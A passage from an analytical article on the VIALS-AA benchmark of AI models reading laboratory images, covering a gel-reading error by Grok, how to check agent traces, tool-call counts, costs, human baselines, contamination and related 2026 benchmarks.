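| Centre of the faint spot | 172.0 | 48.7 kDa | 48.6 kDa | About 4 rows below |
| Lower edge of the spot | 174.0 | 48.1 kDa | 48.0 kDa | About 6 rows below |

The two methods never differ by more than 0.3 kDa, so the choice between them doesn't affect the answer.

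The last column requires the row of the 50 kDa line, which the output does not list. The number and the arrow tip are enough to find it. They are 9.5 rows apart, and the weight falls from 53.0 to 49.7 kDa between them. On a logarithmic scale, the part of that fall from 53.0 to 50 is about 91% of the total:

row of the 50 kDa line = 159 + 9.5 × log(53.0 / 50) / log(53.0 / 49.7) ≈ 167.6

Using the number and the centre of the spot puts the 50 kDa line almost exactly at row 168. Part of the small difference comes from rounding in the recorded weights.

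A linear calculation from the number and the arrow tip also gives 167.6, because a logarithmic curve is nearly straight over such a short distance. Treating the scale as linear therefore would not explain Grok's mistake.

The centre of the spot is about 4 rows below the line, or about 1% of the picture's height. If the spot is roughly symmetrical, its upper edge is near row 170, so the whole spot is below the line. The number is about 9 rows above the line. A model will answer 40–50 kDa if it measures the protein and 50–70 kDa if it measures the number.

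The protein may actually weigh 50 kDa or more, because the reading is only 1.3 kDa, or 2.6%, below that mark, and a gel often gives a protein's weight only to within several percent. But the question asks for the range on the axis, and the spot's position there is clear enough at high magnification. In Astra's enlargement, the gap between the line and the centre of the spot grows from about 4 rows to between 16 and 18.

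### Which object did the model measure?

Grok and Sonnet agreed on the scale but differed over what to measure with it. Grok's picture has the arrow tip on the 50 kDa line, and Sonnet calculated that the tip is at 49.7 kDa, within about a row of that line. The two models worked separately, so this is fairly good evidence that Grok's scale was accurate.

A useful way to check a trace is therefore to find the mark, crop or coordinate that identifies the object, then see what is there in the original image. Grok's last picture marks the number and the arrow tip but not the protein. A biologist could notice this in a few seconds without repeating any of Grok's measurements.

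Numbers that come from code need the same check. Sonnet's program converted row 172 into 48.7 kDa, but Sonnet first had to decide, by eye or from pixel brightness, that the spot was centred on that row. If it had picked the wrong smudge, the result would have looked equally precise.

An agent can also measure the wrong place because enlarging or cropping an image changes the coordinates. Row 172 of the original becomes row 688 in a fourfold enlargement. In a hypothetical crop that starts at row 100 of the original and is enlarged sixfold, it becomes row (172 − 100) × 6, or 432. An agent that doesn't convert back to the original coordinates may measure far from the spot even if the rest of its arithmetic is correct.

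Astra's trace is harder to check because it includes no marks or coordinates. Astra may have read the protein, read the arrow tip, which is also just below the line, or guessed. A model that had narrowed the answer to the two ranges on either side of 50 kDa would guess correctly half the time. Artificial Analysis credits Astra's visual accuracy, which is plausible given its high overall score, but this trace contains little evidence for it.

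### Could any of the checks have exposed the error?

Grok's grid, guide lines and labelled pixels could have revealed a misplaced 50 kDa line, but not that the number was the wrong thing to measure. Measuring the number more precisely gives the same wrong range, however often the model repeats the check.

The thresholds were more promising because they might have separated the spot from the background. But a threshold strict enough to remove the background may also remove a faint spot, leaving the agent to examine only the annotation's dark printed number and arrow.

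In Grok's last picture, the arrow tip was on the boundary between the two ranges, so the tip alone could not justify 50–70 kDa. The arrow pointed down from the number, which suggests that the protein was at or just beyond the tip, on the lower side of the boundary. If Grok had then marked the protein spot, it would probably have found the mistake.

Sonnet's calculation was a better check because it compared several objects that could mark the protein's position. Three of its four points are below 50 kDa, and only the printed number is above it. The output shows that the answer depends on whether the number counts as the protein's position, and that a small error in locating the spot would not matter.

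A laboratory could instruct an agent to return its reading with an enlarged crop in which the measured object is circled, so that a person can easily see which object the agent chose. If the agent is only told to "check carefully", it might look at the wrong object many more times.

### Does the stated reason match what the model did?

Grok's stated reason matches its actions. It cited the number and the leader, the same things it marked in its last picture. The reasoning is wrong, but a biologist who knows the number is only a label can reject the answer after reading one sentence.

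Suppose Grok had instead written that the protein spot was just above the 50 kDa line, while its picture still marked only the number. The explanation would have sounded like a normal reading of a gel. A reader would have had to compare it with the picture to notice that Grok had not marked the spot.

Sonnet's calculation in turn 16 supports the range it submitted in turn 17. Astra's published steps contain its answer but no explanation to compare it with.

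Artificial Analysis grades only the final answer, so Astra's quick look and Sonnet's long measurement earn the same credit, and Grok earns nothing for drawing the 50 kDa line correctly.

A model can also pass with a bad method. If the researchers who annotated this gel had printed "22" below the spot, measuring the number would have given 40–50 kDa. Grok would have been right, and the judge could not have told that it had measured a piece of text. Requiring three correct answers does not solve this, because a model can make the same lucky mistake every time. For some correct answers, the trace is therefore the only evidence of whether the model read the image properly.

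### Applying this to the other examples

The object and the useful check are different in each of the other four example tasks that Artificial Analysis offers.

For the FMO controls, the model needs to check each control sample against the dye it is supposed to lack. A reader should look for a step where the model opens that control's plot and examines the axis for the missing dye. Confirming only that each sample has the right name doesn't test whether somebody mixed the samples up.

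A plasmid digest has a built-in check, because the lengths of the pieces must add up to the length of the whole ring. If enzymes cut a 5,000 bp plasmid in two places and a model reports pieces of 1,500 and 3,000 bp, the total is 500 bp short, so something is wrong. But if the model misreads one cut site by 100 bp, it may report 1,600 and 3,400 bp, which still add up to 5,000. Like Grok's grid, a correct total is evidence against some errors but not others.

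A total count of hydrophobic contacts is almost impossible to review by itself. A marked image or a list naming every contact lets a reader check for omissions, duplicates and contacts of another kind. It also helps the reader catch errors that cancel out in the total, such as missing one real contact and adding a false one.

For the shared ancestor, the trace should show the route from each name back to the point where the two lines meet. A crop that contains both names but cuts off that point can't support the answer, even if the answer is correct. The model may have remembered the classification or picked the nearest printed label.

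### Why did Grok choose the number?

The traces make Artificial Analysis's account of Grok's error convincing, but they don't establish its cause. Grok may have failed to make out the faint spot and used the number instead. Or it may have seen the spot but wrongly believed that the number marked the position to read. A trace records which images a model opened, but not what it detected in them.

Two experiments would help. In the first, a researcher would edit the picture to put the number below the spot and point the arrow up. If Grok then switched to 40–50 kDa, the position of the number was probably determining its answer. If it still answered 50–70 kDa, something else would have to explain the answer.

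The second would separate the two possible causes. The researcher would ask Grok for the row and column of the protein spot's centre, but not its weight. An answer near row 172 would mean that Grok could find the spot but had relied on the number anyway. An answer near row 159 would be less clear, since Grok might have missed the spot or misunderstood the label. The researcher could then darken the spot and ask again. If Grok now found it, the spot had probably been too faint.

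These experiments would need several runs each, because a model's answers vary between runs. Each trace here covers only one attempt. Grok may have answered 40–50 kDa in another run, and Astra may have failed one, so a single successful trace does not show that the model earned the point.

Artificial Analysis also chose these runs to illustrate different approaches, so they are not a fair sample of how the three models behave. They do not show that long inspection causes mistakes. Grok may have run longer because the spot was hard for it to detect, and that difficulty may also have caused its wrong answer. Sonnet took three times as many turns as Astra, and both were right.

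## Whether more inspection and more money buy better answers

Claude Sonnet 5.5 worked longer than GPT-6 Astra on the gel, and it tends to work for a long time on the rest of the benchmark too. Artificial Analysis found that it made 3.6 times as many tool calls per task as GPT-6.1 Sol, but the two models scored 60% and 59%, a difference of one or two questions out of 161.

More intelligent models also tend to call fewer tools, according to Artificial Analysis. But models differ in many ways besides how much they inspect images, and those differences could produce the same pattern even if every extra look were useful. These findings therefore don't show that close inspection wastes money.

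### Why better models might call fewer tools

Tool calls are a rough measure of inspection. Astra's first step on the gel only listed the files and checked the image's size, but a single call in another run might crop the image, measure a band and draw a line. A model that writes long scripts makes fewer calls than one that does the same work in small steps.

"More intelligent" presumably means a higher score on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which gives 70% of its weight to tests that involve tools. A model that ranks high on it is therefore probably good at using tools. It may need fewer calls because its code runs the first time or it enlarges the right part of the picture straight away.

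Visual ability probably matters as well. A model that can read a faint band in the original image has no reason to enlarge it, while one that can't will crop the image repeatedly and perhaps still get the answer wrong. In that case, the cropping is a result of weak vision, and doing less of it would not improve the model's answers.

Question difficulty has a similar effect within a single model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model makes 5 calls on each easy question and gets 90% right, and makes 20 calls on each hard one and gets 40% right. Its long runs fail far more often than its short ones. But if it would have got only 10% of the hard questions right with 5 calls, the extra inspection quadrupled its success on them.

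Claude Sonnet 5.5 made 3.6 times as many calls as GPT-6.1 Sol on VIALS-AA, but some of that difference probably comes from how the models generally work. On Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), where agents investigate biological data, Sonnet scored 81.11% and Sol 79.63%. Sonnet used 8.3 million tokens per test, compared with about 568,000 for Sol, and took twice as long. That test is about analysing data, so difficulty reading images is unlikely to explain Sonnet's extra work there. If Sonnet does more work than Sol on most kinds of task, its extra calls on VIALS-AA are weak evidence of how much inspection a laboratory image needs.

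### Models that cannot see the image

Artificial Analysis also looks at how models without native vision interpret the images, which they can do only through code.

On the gel, such a model might use Tesseract to read and locate the printed "22" and the numbers on the axis. It could then calculate a molecular weight for any row of the image. Finding the protein would be harder, because the model would have to print out the brightness of the pixels around the "22" and recognise a faint spot in a grid of numbers. If it used the position of the "22" instead of the protein's, it would get about 53 kDa, the same wrong answer as Grok 4.7.

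A plasmid map with a printed position beside each feature should be much easier, because once Tesseract has read the labels, most of the remaining work is subtracting positions.

These models could also contribute to the trend in tool calls. Because they lack vision, they need a call for almost every fact about the image, so any that rank low on the Intelligence Index would make weaker models look like heavier users of tools. That pattern would not help anyone decide how long a model with vision should spend on an image.

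### When extra work has helped

The best evidence that inspection helps comes from testing the same model with and without tools. In August, tools raised accuracy by up to 43 points. It is harder to say how much an agent gains by continuing to inspect an image after it has looked closely a few times.

Lau and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol did better in the harness where it used more tokens, but Claude Opus 5 used about 30% more tokens in Claude Code than in OpenCode and did no better. The harnesses differed in other ways too, so neither comparison isolates the effect of using more tokens.

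Older models showed a similar pattern on VisualToolBench, Scale AI's test of tool use on images. OpenAI's o3 made 16,116 tool calls, more than any other model, but GPT-5 outperformed it with 10,212. In the three models that Scale AI analysed in detail, visual perception errors accounted for 71% to 82% of mistakes, even with tools. The test allowed at most 20 calls per task. Grok viewed images 20 times on the one gel, so today's agents can work well past that limit.

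Tools don't always help as much as they did in August. *VRIQ* (2026) tested vision-language models on visual puzzles and found only modest improvements from tools. Average accuracy was about 28% on abstract puzzles, close to guessing, and 45% on puzzles with natural images. About 56% of failures came from perception alone, 43% from perception and reasoning together, and 1% from reasoning alone.

A model can have trouble reading images and still get little help from tools. One possible reason is that many laboratory questions require a length, a position or a count, which code can supply once the model has found the right object. The benefit of tools probably also depends on the model. On the same VIALS questions, Kimi K3 tripled its score with tools, while GLM-4.6V scored lower with them.

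Artificial Analysis may already have the data for a better comparison. Kimi K3.1 Pro answered about 48 questions correctly on some attempts and incorrectly on others. Comparing the number of tool calls in its right and wrong attempts at the same question would hold visual ability and question difficulty constant. The result would still need careful interpretation, because an attempt that starts badly may run longer as the model tries to recover.

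A clearer test would be to run one model with limits of 5, 10 and 20 turns as well as the current 100, telling it the limit in advance. The results would show where its score stops rising, and a laboratory could then set its own limit near that point.

### How the cost per task is calculated

Agents that inspect more usually cost more, though the number of calls is a poor guide to the bill. To get the cost per task, Artificial Analysis multiplies the number of tokens of each type by the model's price for that type, adds up the results and divides by the number of tasks. It averages token use over the three runs, so the figure is the cost of one attempt at one question. The calculation covers five types of token:

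- input tokens, for text and images the model has not processed before
- cache-write tokens, for material the developer's system stores for later turns
- cache-read tokens, for stored material that the model uses again
- reasoning tokens, which the model produces while working towards an answer
- answer tokens

The cache matters because an agent normally sends the whole conversation back to the model on every turn. If each turn adds t tokens to the conversation, the model reads t tokens on the first turn, 2t on the second, and so on. Over n turns, the total is:

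tokens read = t × n × (n + 1) / 2

The model therefore reads 21t tokens in a run of 6 turns and 171t in a run of 18 turns, about eight times as many for three times the turns.

Most of that is old material, which developers usually charge less for. For GLM-4.5V, an older vision-language model, Artificial Analysis lists prices of $0.60 per million input tokens and $1.80 per million output tokens. It also lists an average price of $0.38 per million for cached, new input and output tokens in a 7:2:1 ratio, which implies that cached tokens cost about $0.11 per million. If they cost as much as new input tokens, the average would be $0.72, nearly twice as high.

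Artificial Analysis calculates VIALS-AA costs using a "representative cache hit rate" for each model, a typical share of input that comes from the cache. The cost is therefore an estimate of what an ordinary customer would pay. A laboratory whose requests miss the cache more often would pay more, especially for long runs.

The figures leave out the cost of the LLM judge. This makes sense for a laboratory, which would have no reference answer and so would not pay for a judge. It also makes the cheapest models look slightly cheaper relative to the others. If judging one answer cost a tenth of a cent, it would add more than 5% to the lowest cost in the results and less than 0.1% to the highest.

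### From two cents to $1.77

The cheapest model was GPT-6 Luna (max) at $0.02 per task, and the most expensive was Grok 4.7 (xhigh) at $1.77. The ratio of these figures is about 88, but Artificial Analysis puts it at nearly 99.

Both are right, because $0.02 is rounded. Any cost between 1.5 and 2.5 cents rounds to two cents, so the ratio could be anywhere from about 71 to 118. A ratio of nearly 99 means Luna cost about 1.8 cents per task.

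A full run is 483 attempts. It costs about $29 with GPT-6.1 Sol, at $0.06 per task, and about $855 with Grok, at $1.77 per task. Luna's run cost less than $9.

The cheaper models are therefore easy to retest. Running Sol through the whole benchmark ten times would cost about $290 and show how much its score changes between runs, and so how often chance alone produces a gap of two or three questions. It would not show how Sol would do on different questions.

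### What tools cost in August

Lau and colleagues were much more worried about cost, because their agents used 10 to 432 times as many tokens per attempt as the same models did in direct viewing.

The cost in dollars rose less. The last two columns of the table show the average cost of each correct answer, which is the cost of an attempt divided by the model's accuracy.

| Model and harness | Increase in tokens | Cost, direct | Cost, with tools | Per correct answer, direct | Per correct answer, with tools |
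|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 40× | $0.037 | $0.271 | $0.14 | $0.55 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenCode | 11× | $0.037 | $0.155 | $0.14 | $0.38 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 182× | $0.065 | $1.047 | $0.27 | $1.63 |
| Claude Opus 5, OpenCode | 139× | $0.065 | $0.917 | $0.27 | $1.39 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, OpenCode | 285× | $0.024 | $0.716 | $0.11 | $2.03 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash, OpenCode | 432× | $0.007 | $0.374 | $0.03 | $0.62 |
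| Grok 4.6, OpenCode | 37× | $0.049 | $0.337 | $0.24 | $0.74 |
| Kimi K3, OpenCode | 28× | $0.239 | $0.676 | $1.14 | $1.05 |
| GLM-4.6V, OpenCode | 10× | $0.003 | $0.011 | $0.03 | $0.16 |

With tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash used 432 times as many tokens but cost only 56 times as much, probably largely because cached tokens are cheap. Most of the other models cost 3 to 16 times as much with tools as without.

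Kimi K3 is the exception in the last two columns. It was already expensive in direct viewing, and with tools its accuracy rose by a slightly larger proportion than its cost, so each correct answer cost a little less.

For the other models, direct viewing gives cheaper correct answers, but this saves money only if somebody can pick out the correct ones. Without tools, Gemini 3.7 Flash was right about a quarter of the time and highly confident nearly all of the time. A biologist would therefore have to check every answer. At an assumed wage of $60 an hour, five minutes of checking costs $5, far more than the 37 cents that tools added.

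Models that cost more were also not reliably more accurate. Gemini 3.1 Pro with tools cost nearly twice as much per attempt as Gemini 3.7 Flash and scored 25 points lower.

By November, cost was a much weaker objection to tools. GPT-6.1 Sol, working as an agent, cost $0.06 per attempt, while a single direct look by Claude Opus 5 had cost $0.065 in August. The two evaluations calculated agent costs differently, since Lau and colleagues took theirs from the software that ran the agents, but small accounting differences could not explain a gap this large. Sol got 59% of the questions right on all three attempts, while Opus 5 without tools was right on 24% of its attempts.

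### The best score at each price

Artificial Analysis plots each model's score against its cost and marks the Pareto frontier. A model is on the frontier if no other tested model beats it on one of the two measures without doing worse on the other. Five models are on it:

- GPT-6 Luna (max)
- GPT-6.1 Terra (max)
- GPT-6.1 Sol (max)
- GPT-6 Astra (max)
- Gemini 4 Carbon (high)

On the frontier, a higher score always costs more. Luna, the cheapest model tested, must therefore have the lowest score of the five frontier models, and Gemini 4 Carbon must have the highest cost. Neither Claude Opus 5.5 nor Claude Sonnet 5.5 is on the frontier, so for each of them, another model scored at least as high at the same or lower cost.

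Gemini's place on the frontier depends on a two-question lead over Astra that could easily be chance. Astra is cheaper, so if it had got two more questions right and tied with Gemini, Gemini would have dropped off the frontier. The frontier also covers only the settings that the company tested. A Claude model at lower effort would cost less and might be on the frontier even with a lower score.

The same five models are also on the frontier in Artificial Analysis' *Multimodal Knowledge Agent (MKA) benchmark* (2026), which is better evidence that they are good value. Agents in that test produce reports, spreadsheets and marked-up images. Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score at $31.97 per task. Gemini 4 Carbon scored about two points lower at $6.29, and GPT-6.1 Sol was within ten points of the top at $1.11.

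Artificial Analysis ran both tests in the Stirrup harness. If Stirrup happens to suit OpenAI's models, it would favour them in both, which limits what we can conclude from the agreement between the tests. But the tasks are quite different, so luck on the 161 laboratory questions would not carry over to the other test.

### Is Claude Opus 5.5 worth thirty times the price?

GPT-6.1 Sol scored 59% and cost $0.06, about a thirtieth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 61%. Opus must have cost a little less than Grok, the most expensive model at $1.77.

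A full run of Opus would then cost about $821, compared with $29 for Sol. For the extra $792, Opus answered three or four more questions correctly, which is at least $198 per additional correct answer. A gap that small could disappear in a second run of the test.

A laboratory could also spend some of the difference on running Sol several times. Five attempts would cost $0.30, less than a fifth of the price of one Opus attempt, and a biologist could then check the images on which the answers differed. This would catch occasional slips, but not a mistake that Sol makes every time.

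If Opus's two-point lead is real, the case for it is stronger than these figures suggest. If the lead meant that Opus was right on two more images in every hundred, using it instead of Sol on 100,000 images would prevent 2,000 mistakes. Opus would cost $170,000 and Sol $6,000, so the extra $164,000 works out to $82 for each mistake prevented. Many laboratory mistakes cost more than that, since a misread gel can lead a researcher to repeat days of work.

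The choice therefore depends much more on whether the lead is real than on the price of tokens, and 161 questions are too few to tell. If exactly one of the two models were right on a fifth of the images, distinguishing a two-point gap from chance would take about 1,900 images with known answers. Running both models once on all of them would cost about $3,300. Preparing the answers would cost far more, because a single expert reading of each image would take about 500 hours at the 16 minutes per question that Lau and colleagues' experts took.

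A company planning to process 100,000 images might find that worthwhile. A laboratory with a few dozen gels would do better to use Sol and have someone check the answers.

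## What the score can and cannot stand for

Gemini 4 Carbon got 64% of the VIALS-AA questions right three times out of three. This result doesn't establish whether Gemini can read laboratory images, partly because nobody has published a human score on the same questions.

### How would a scientist do?

Lau and colleagues call the questions straightforward for scientists with the right training, but they tested only the models. Many readers will therefore compare 64% with an imagined human score of about 100%.

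That is probably too generous to the humans. Someone with an 86% chance of answering each question correctly on each attempt would also expect to score about 64% under pass^3. A real scientist with that accuracy would score higher if their mistakes repeated, as they often would. For example, a microbiologist who wrongly leaves the disk out when measuring a zone of inhibition will do so every time, and fail the same questions on every attempt. If all the mistakes repeated this way, the score would be 86%.

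Handshake AI kept only questions on which its experts eventually agreed, which is the best evidence that scientists can answer them. But each attempt took 16 minutes on average, and filtering by agreement can make experts look better than they are.

Suppose every expert has an 80% chance (an invented figure) of getting any question right, and two experts never make the same mistake. If Handshake AI keeps only the questions on which two experts agree, those two will have answered every question on the finished test correctly. A third expert would still get only about 80%. In reality, some questions are harder than others and the filter removes many of the hard ones, so the third expert would score higher than 80%, though not necessarily close to 100%.

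Some benchmarks do have measured human scores. For GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, Artificial Analysis lists 65% for experts with PhDs and 34% for skilled non-experts with web access. GPQA is meant to be hard, so the 65% can't be used to estimate how experts would score on VIALS, but it would be useful to test non-experts on VIALS too. If careful people with no training in biology scored 50% with a ruler and image software, much of the benchmark would be testing measurement rather than scientific knowledge.

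A comparison with humans would also depend on which humans were tested. Handshake AI's contributors worked only in their own fields, while a model answers questions from all eight domains. An immunologist who checks FMO controls every week may be poor at reading phylogenetic trees. A panel of specialists is the right comparison for a drug company that employs them, but a single biologist might be the right one for a small laboratory with no specialists to ask.

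The study would be fairly cheap. At 16 minutes a question, one pass through the benchmark takes about 43 hours. Having three new specialists answer each question would take 129 hours and cost about $7,700 at $60 an hour. Their average could be compared with a model's mean accuracy, and no specialist would have to answer the same question three times.

New specialists would also expose faulty reference answers, because several of them would give the same answer and be marked wrong. Lau and colleagues cite an audit which estimated that 29% of the biology and chemistry answers in Humanity's Last Exam are untrustworthy, although experts had vetted that test too. Handshake AI's checks look more thorough, but even a 5% error rate would leave eight questions with wrong reference answers, equal to the gap between first and fifth place at launch.

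Specialists probably score higher than 64%, but nobody knows by how much. A laboratory thinking of replacing a person's readings with a model's needs to know the difference. Whatever humans score, the models' error rate is too high for a laboratory to use their readings without checking them.

### Had the models already seen the questions?

VIALS has been public since August. Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October, at least eight weeks later, so a developer could have included the questions in a model's training, perhaps by accident. Handshake AI checked that its tasks were not already online, but that check guards against this problem only for models trained before the release.

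The paper prints the reference answers to at least eleven questions, about 7% of the benchmark, including the 989 cells, the three plasmid features and Enterobacterales. A model that had learned only those answers could gain up to seven points, enough to change the ranking.

Large-scale memorisation is unlikely. A model that had learned the answers should give them every time, but GPT-6 Astra was inconsistent on about 20 questions and never solved about 40. Claude Opus 5, which Lau and colleagues tested for the paper that introduced the benchmark, probably reached a pass^3 of 46% to 58% with tools. Any benefit the newer models got from exposure would therefore be limited to the remaining 6 to 18 points, which also include any real progress they made.

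The simplest way to check whether models remembered a few answers is to drop the questions whose answers the paper prints and recalculate the scores. Artificial Analysis could do this without running anything again.

Handshake AI is preparing hundreds of private tasks, which would allow a stronger check for exposure to the public questions. A model might score lower on the private questions only because they are harder, but comparing it with an older model can correct for this. Suppose Claude Opus 5 scored 50% on the public questions and 45% on the private ones, while Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% and 50%. Opus's drop would suggest that the private set is about 5 points harder, and the other 9 points of Gemini's drop would suggest exposure.

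The private questions are not entirely private, because testing a model that runs only on its developer's servers means sending the questions to those servers, though without the answers.

### What the questions leave out

VIALS concentrates on common image types in high-value work. Its seven named domains do not include mass spectra, electron micrographs or the amplification curves that biologists use to measure amounts of DNA. A model's score on gels is weak evidence of how well it reads any of these, because scores varied so much between domains in August.

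The lack of ambiguous data matters more. Lau and colleagues acknowledge that professionals interpret many images that are hard to read because of noise. Handshake AI's process tends to remove such questions because the experts have to agree. "Cannot determine" is always wrong under the grading rules, so a model loses nothing by guessing. In a laboratory, the best answer is sometimes that the gel is too smeared to read and should be run again. A model that always gives a number could come top of VIALS-AA and still be dangerous to rely on.

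Using clear images is defensible because a grader needs a settled answer, and there isn't one when two scientists disagree about a smeared band. Clear images are also a reasonable place to start. A model that puts a protein on the wrong side of the 50 kDa mark on a readable gel is unlikely to do better on a bad one, so failing VIALS-AA is more informative than passing it.

VIALS-AA also doesn't test how a scientist decides what to do after reading an image. Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) tested that decision in *LabBench*, using 20 tasks built from real laboratory records. In each task, the agent gets the records that existed at some point in a project and has to commit to the next step. Its answer is marked against 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on what the laboratory decided. The two best agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the criteria. Across all five agents,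 the pass rate was 47% on criteria about identifying something and 21% on criteria about choosing or ranking. No agent met any of the 13 criteria on which experiment should come first.

One of these tasks shows how an agent can read an image correctly and still make the wrong decision. A laboratory had tried two ways of cutting DNA into fragments for sequencing. The first gave fragment lengths that peaked at 210 base pairs, with few long fragments. The second peaked at 238 but left a broad shoulder of long fragments that the enzyme had not cut properly. The laboratory chose the first, but all five agents chose the second because of its larger peak. They would have received full marks on a VIALS-style question about where the peak lies.

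When Reilly and colleagues added a sentence telling GPT-6 Astra to judge each trace by its whole size distribution, it made the same choice as the laboratory. They tried similar hints on four other decisions that every agent had got wrong, and Astra got all four right. They conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not reliably use it. However, some of the hints come rather close to the answer. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second, and the hint described which kind of experiment to rank first.

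They also say that agents are good at interpreting earlier experiments, which seems too generous because the pass rate on criteria about measuring or reading something out was only 30%. Each agent ran once per task. Gamow Labs, the company behind the test, offers to make more such tasks for customers, so it has much the same interest as Handshake AI in results that show agents falling short.

DeepTech's *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026), an article in Chinese, describes the AI Scientists' Last Exam, a test in which models direct experiments in automated laboratories. Seven models completed 4,079 real experiments. GPT-5.5 scored 90.74 for optimising recipes in simulation and 16.46 with real equipment. In one run, Claude repeated an old recipe, got a different result and correctly concluded that the system had changed. But it kept mixing measurements from before and after the change, and recovered only in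 the last round. No question in VIALS could reveal this failure to act on a correct conclusion.

### Other tests from 2026

Several other tests cover related subjects. On the day Artificial Analysis published its results, OpenAI released BioBasicsBench, which it built with Ligo, an enzyme design company. OpenAI's *Introducing LifeSciBench* (2026) had described a larger test in June. Google DeepMind built the Multimodal Knowledge Agent evaluation (MKA), which Artificial Analysis runs. Google DeepMind researchers also produced a test of easy questions, which Kelly and colleagues (2026) describe in *Humanity's First Exam*.

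| Test | What the model does | What the score counts | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIALS-AA | Answers 161 short questions about laboratory images | Questions right three times out of three | 64%, Gemini 4 Carbon |
| BioBasicsBench | Handles 100 routine tasks with raw data from real experiments | Share of the available points | 66.7%, GPT-6 Astra |
| LifeSciBench | Answers 750 research requests, about half with files or links | Tasks that earn at least 70% of the points | 36.1%, GPT-Rosalind |
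| LabBench | Chooses the next step in 20 real projects | Share of criteria met | 40.8%, GPT-6 Astra |
| MKA | Produces reports, spreadsheets and marked-up images from 200 sets of visual files | Weighted share of the harder criteria met | 57%, Claude Fable 5.2 |
| MMMU-Pro | Answers academic questions about images from 30 disciplines | Share of questions right | 89%, GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Humanity's First Exam | Answers 544 questions that people find easy | Questions right on repeated tries and close variants | 86%, average of the five best models |

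The percentages in the last column are not directly comparable because the scoring rules differ so much. The kinds of error and the order of the models are more useful.

BioBasicsBench is the closest to VIALS in content. Its agents work with gels, plates of colonies, microscope images and instrument readings, and must find errors and judge whether the evidence supports a conclusion. DeepTech reports that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the points and GPT-5.6 Sol 43.8%, a difference of 23 points. On VIALS with tools, GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 49% in August, and Astra must have averaged between 67% and 71% in November, a difference of 18 to 22 points. The tests are set up differently, so the close match is partly luck, but the results suggest similar progress.

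Astra's mistakes on BioBasicsBench are familiar too. In one task, it missed some colonies and counted empty spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. Another task used colony PCR, in which a biologist copies a stretch of DNA from each colony and runs it on a gel to find the colonies that carry the right version. Astra told the two band patterns apart but mixed up which version each one represented, so it picked the wrong colony.

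VIALS would mark both answers wrong, but a 12% error in a colony count often changes nothing, while the other mistake could lead someone to grow the wrong bacteria.

OpenAI argues that benchmarks built on images selected for scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday laboratory work. This criticism applies to only part of VIALS, since some of its images are unpublished.

OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind also did worse on LifeSciBench tasks that came with files or web links, passing 28.1% of them compared with 45.1% of the text-only tasks. It improved on GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the tasks with files or links and by 15 points on the text-only ones. However, the files include long DNA sequences and tables as well as pictures, and the tasks that use them may be harder for other reasons. Replacing each file with a written description, as Jaiswal and colleagues did with diagrams, would help show how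 much of the difference comes from reading the files.

On LifeSciBench, GPT-Rosalind did worst on numeric answers, passing 14.8%. OpenAI suggests that strict grading may explain some of this, since a small difference in calculation or format can fail an otherwise good answer. On 109 tasks, the model passed less than 20% of the time but earned at least half the points. Short-answer tests like VIALS-AA cannot measure such partial success. OpenAI also warns that a high LifeSciBench score is evidence about self-contained tasks rather than about how much a model speeds up research, and the same surely holds for VIALS-AA.

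#### Failing at easy pictures

Humanity's First Exam covers simple, everyday questions that don't require a doctorate (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*). Kelly and colleagues found that the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these than with text.

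This is fairly good evidence that models still have trouble seeing, apart from any gaps in their knowledge of biology. It doesn't show how large the problem is on laboratory images, because Kelly and colleagues built their test from questions that some model had already got wrong. The test will therefore overrepresent whatever models are bad at.

Humanity's First Exam is also stricter than VIALS-AA in one respect, because it changes the questions slightly between tries (Levytam, 2026, *Google Launches 'Humanity's First Exam' to Test AI Reliability*), whereas VIALS-AA repeats the same question. Moving the printed "22" in the gel question between tries would catch a model that measures the number instead of the protein. Handshake AI could make such variants quite easily for the images it generates with software, for example by flipping some branches of a phylogenetic tree.

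#### Why Gemini scores 89% on one image test and 64% on another

Part of the gap between Gemini 4 Carbon's scores on MMMU-Pro and VIALS-AA comes from the scoring. If Gemini had an 89% chance of answering each MMMU-Pro question correctly, requiring it to be right three times out of three would lower its score to about 70%. The real drop would be smaller, because a model gets many questions right every time.

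The scoring cannot explain the whole gap. Gemini's mean accuracy on VIALS-AA was at most 88%, even with tools, so the laboratory questions are at least a little harder for it, and probably much harder. Lau and colleagues point out that MMMU-Pro draws on exams and textbooks, whose pictures are usually chosen or drawn to illustrate a point clearly.

Gemini 4 Carbon scores only 28% on GDP.pdf, about 5 points below the highest scores Artificial Analysis has measured on that test. So a single figure for how well a model "understands images" means almost nothing without the name of the test.

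#### Where the rankings differ

Gemini 4 Carbon finished slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 on both VIALS-AA and MKA. It came second to Claude Fable 5.2 on MKA, but this doesn't contradict VIALS-AA, because Fable 5.2 came out too late for the VIALS-AA launch.

Fable's lead is doubtful. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 edges Gemini 4 Carbon on Google's benchmark*, gives scores of 73.3% for Fable and 71.9% for Gemini, and notes that Google treats the gap as noise in its report. The figures from Artificial Analysis are lower, probably because its main score leaves out the baseline criteria that most models should meet.

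MKA's results by industry match VIALS-AA fairly well. Gemini 4 Argon, an earlier Google model, leads MKA's science tasks and Gemini 4 Carbon leads healthcare, while Fable leads in engineering, business and three other industries. But MKA has 200 tasks across ten industries, so each lead is based on roughly 20 tasks. The two tests also use the same harness and the same judge, GPT-6 Luna, so they are not fully independent.

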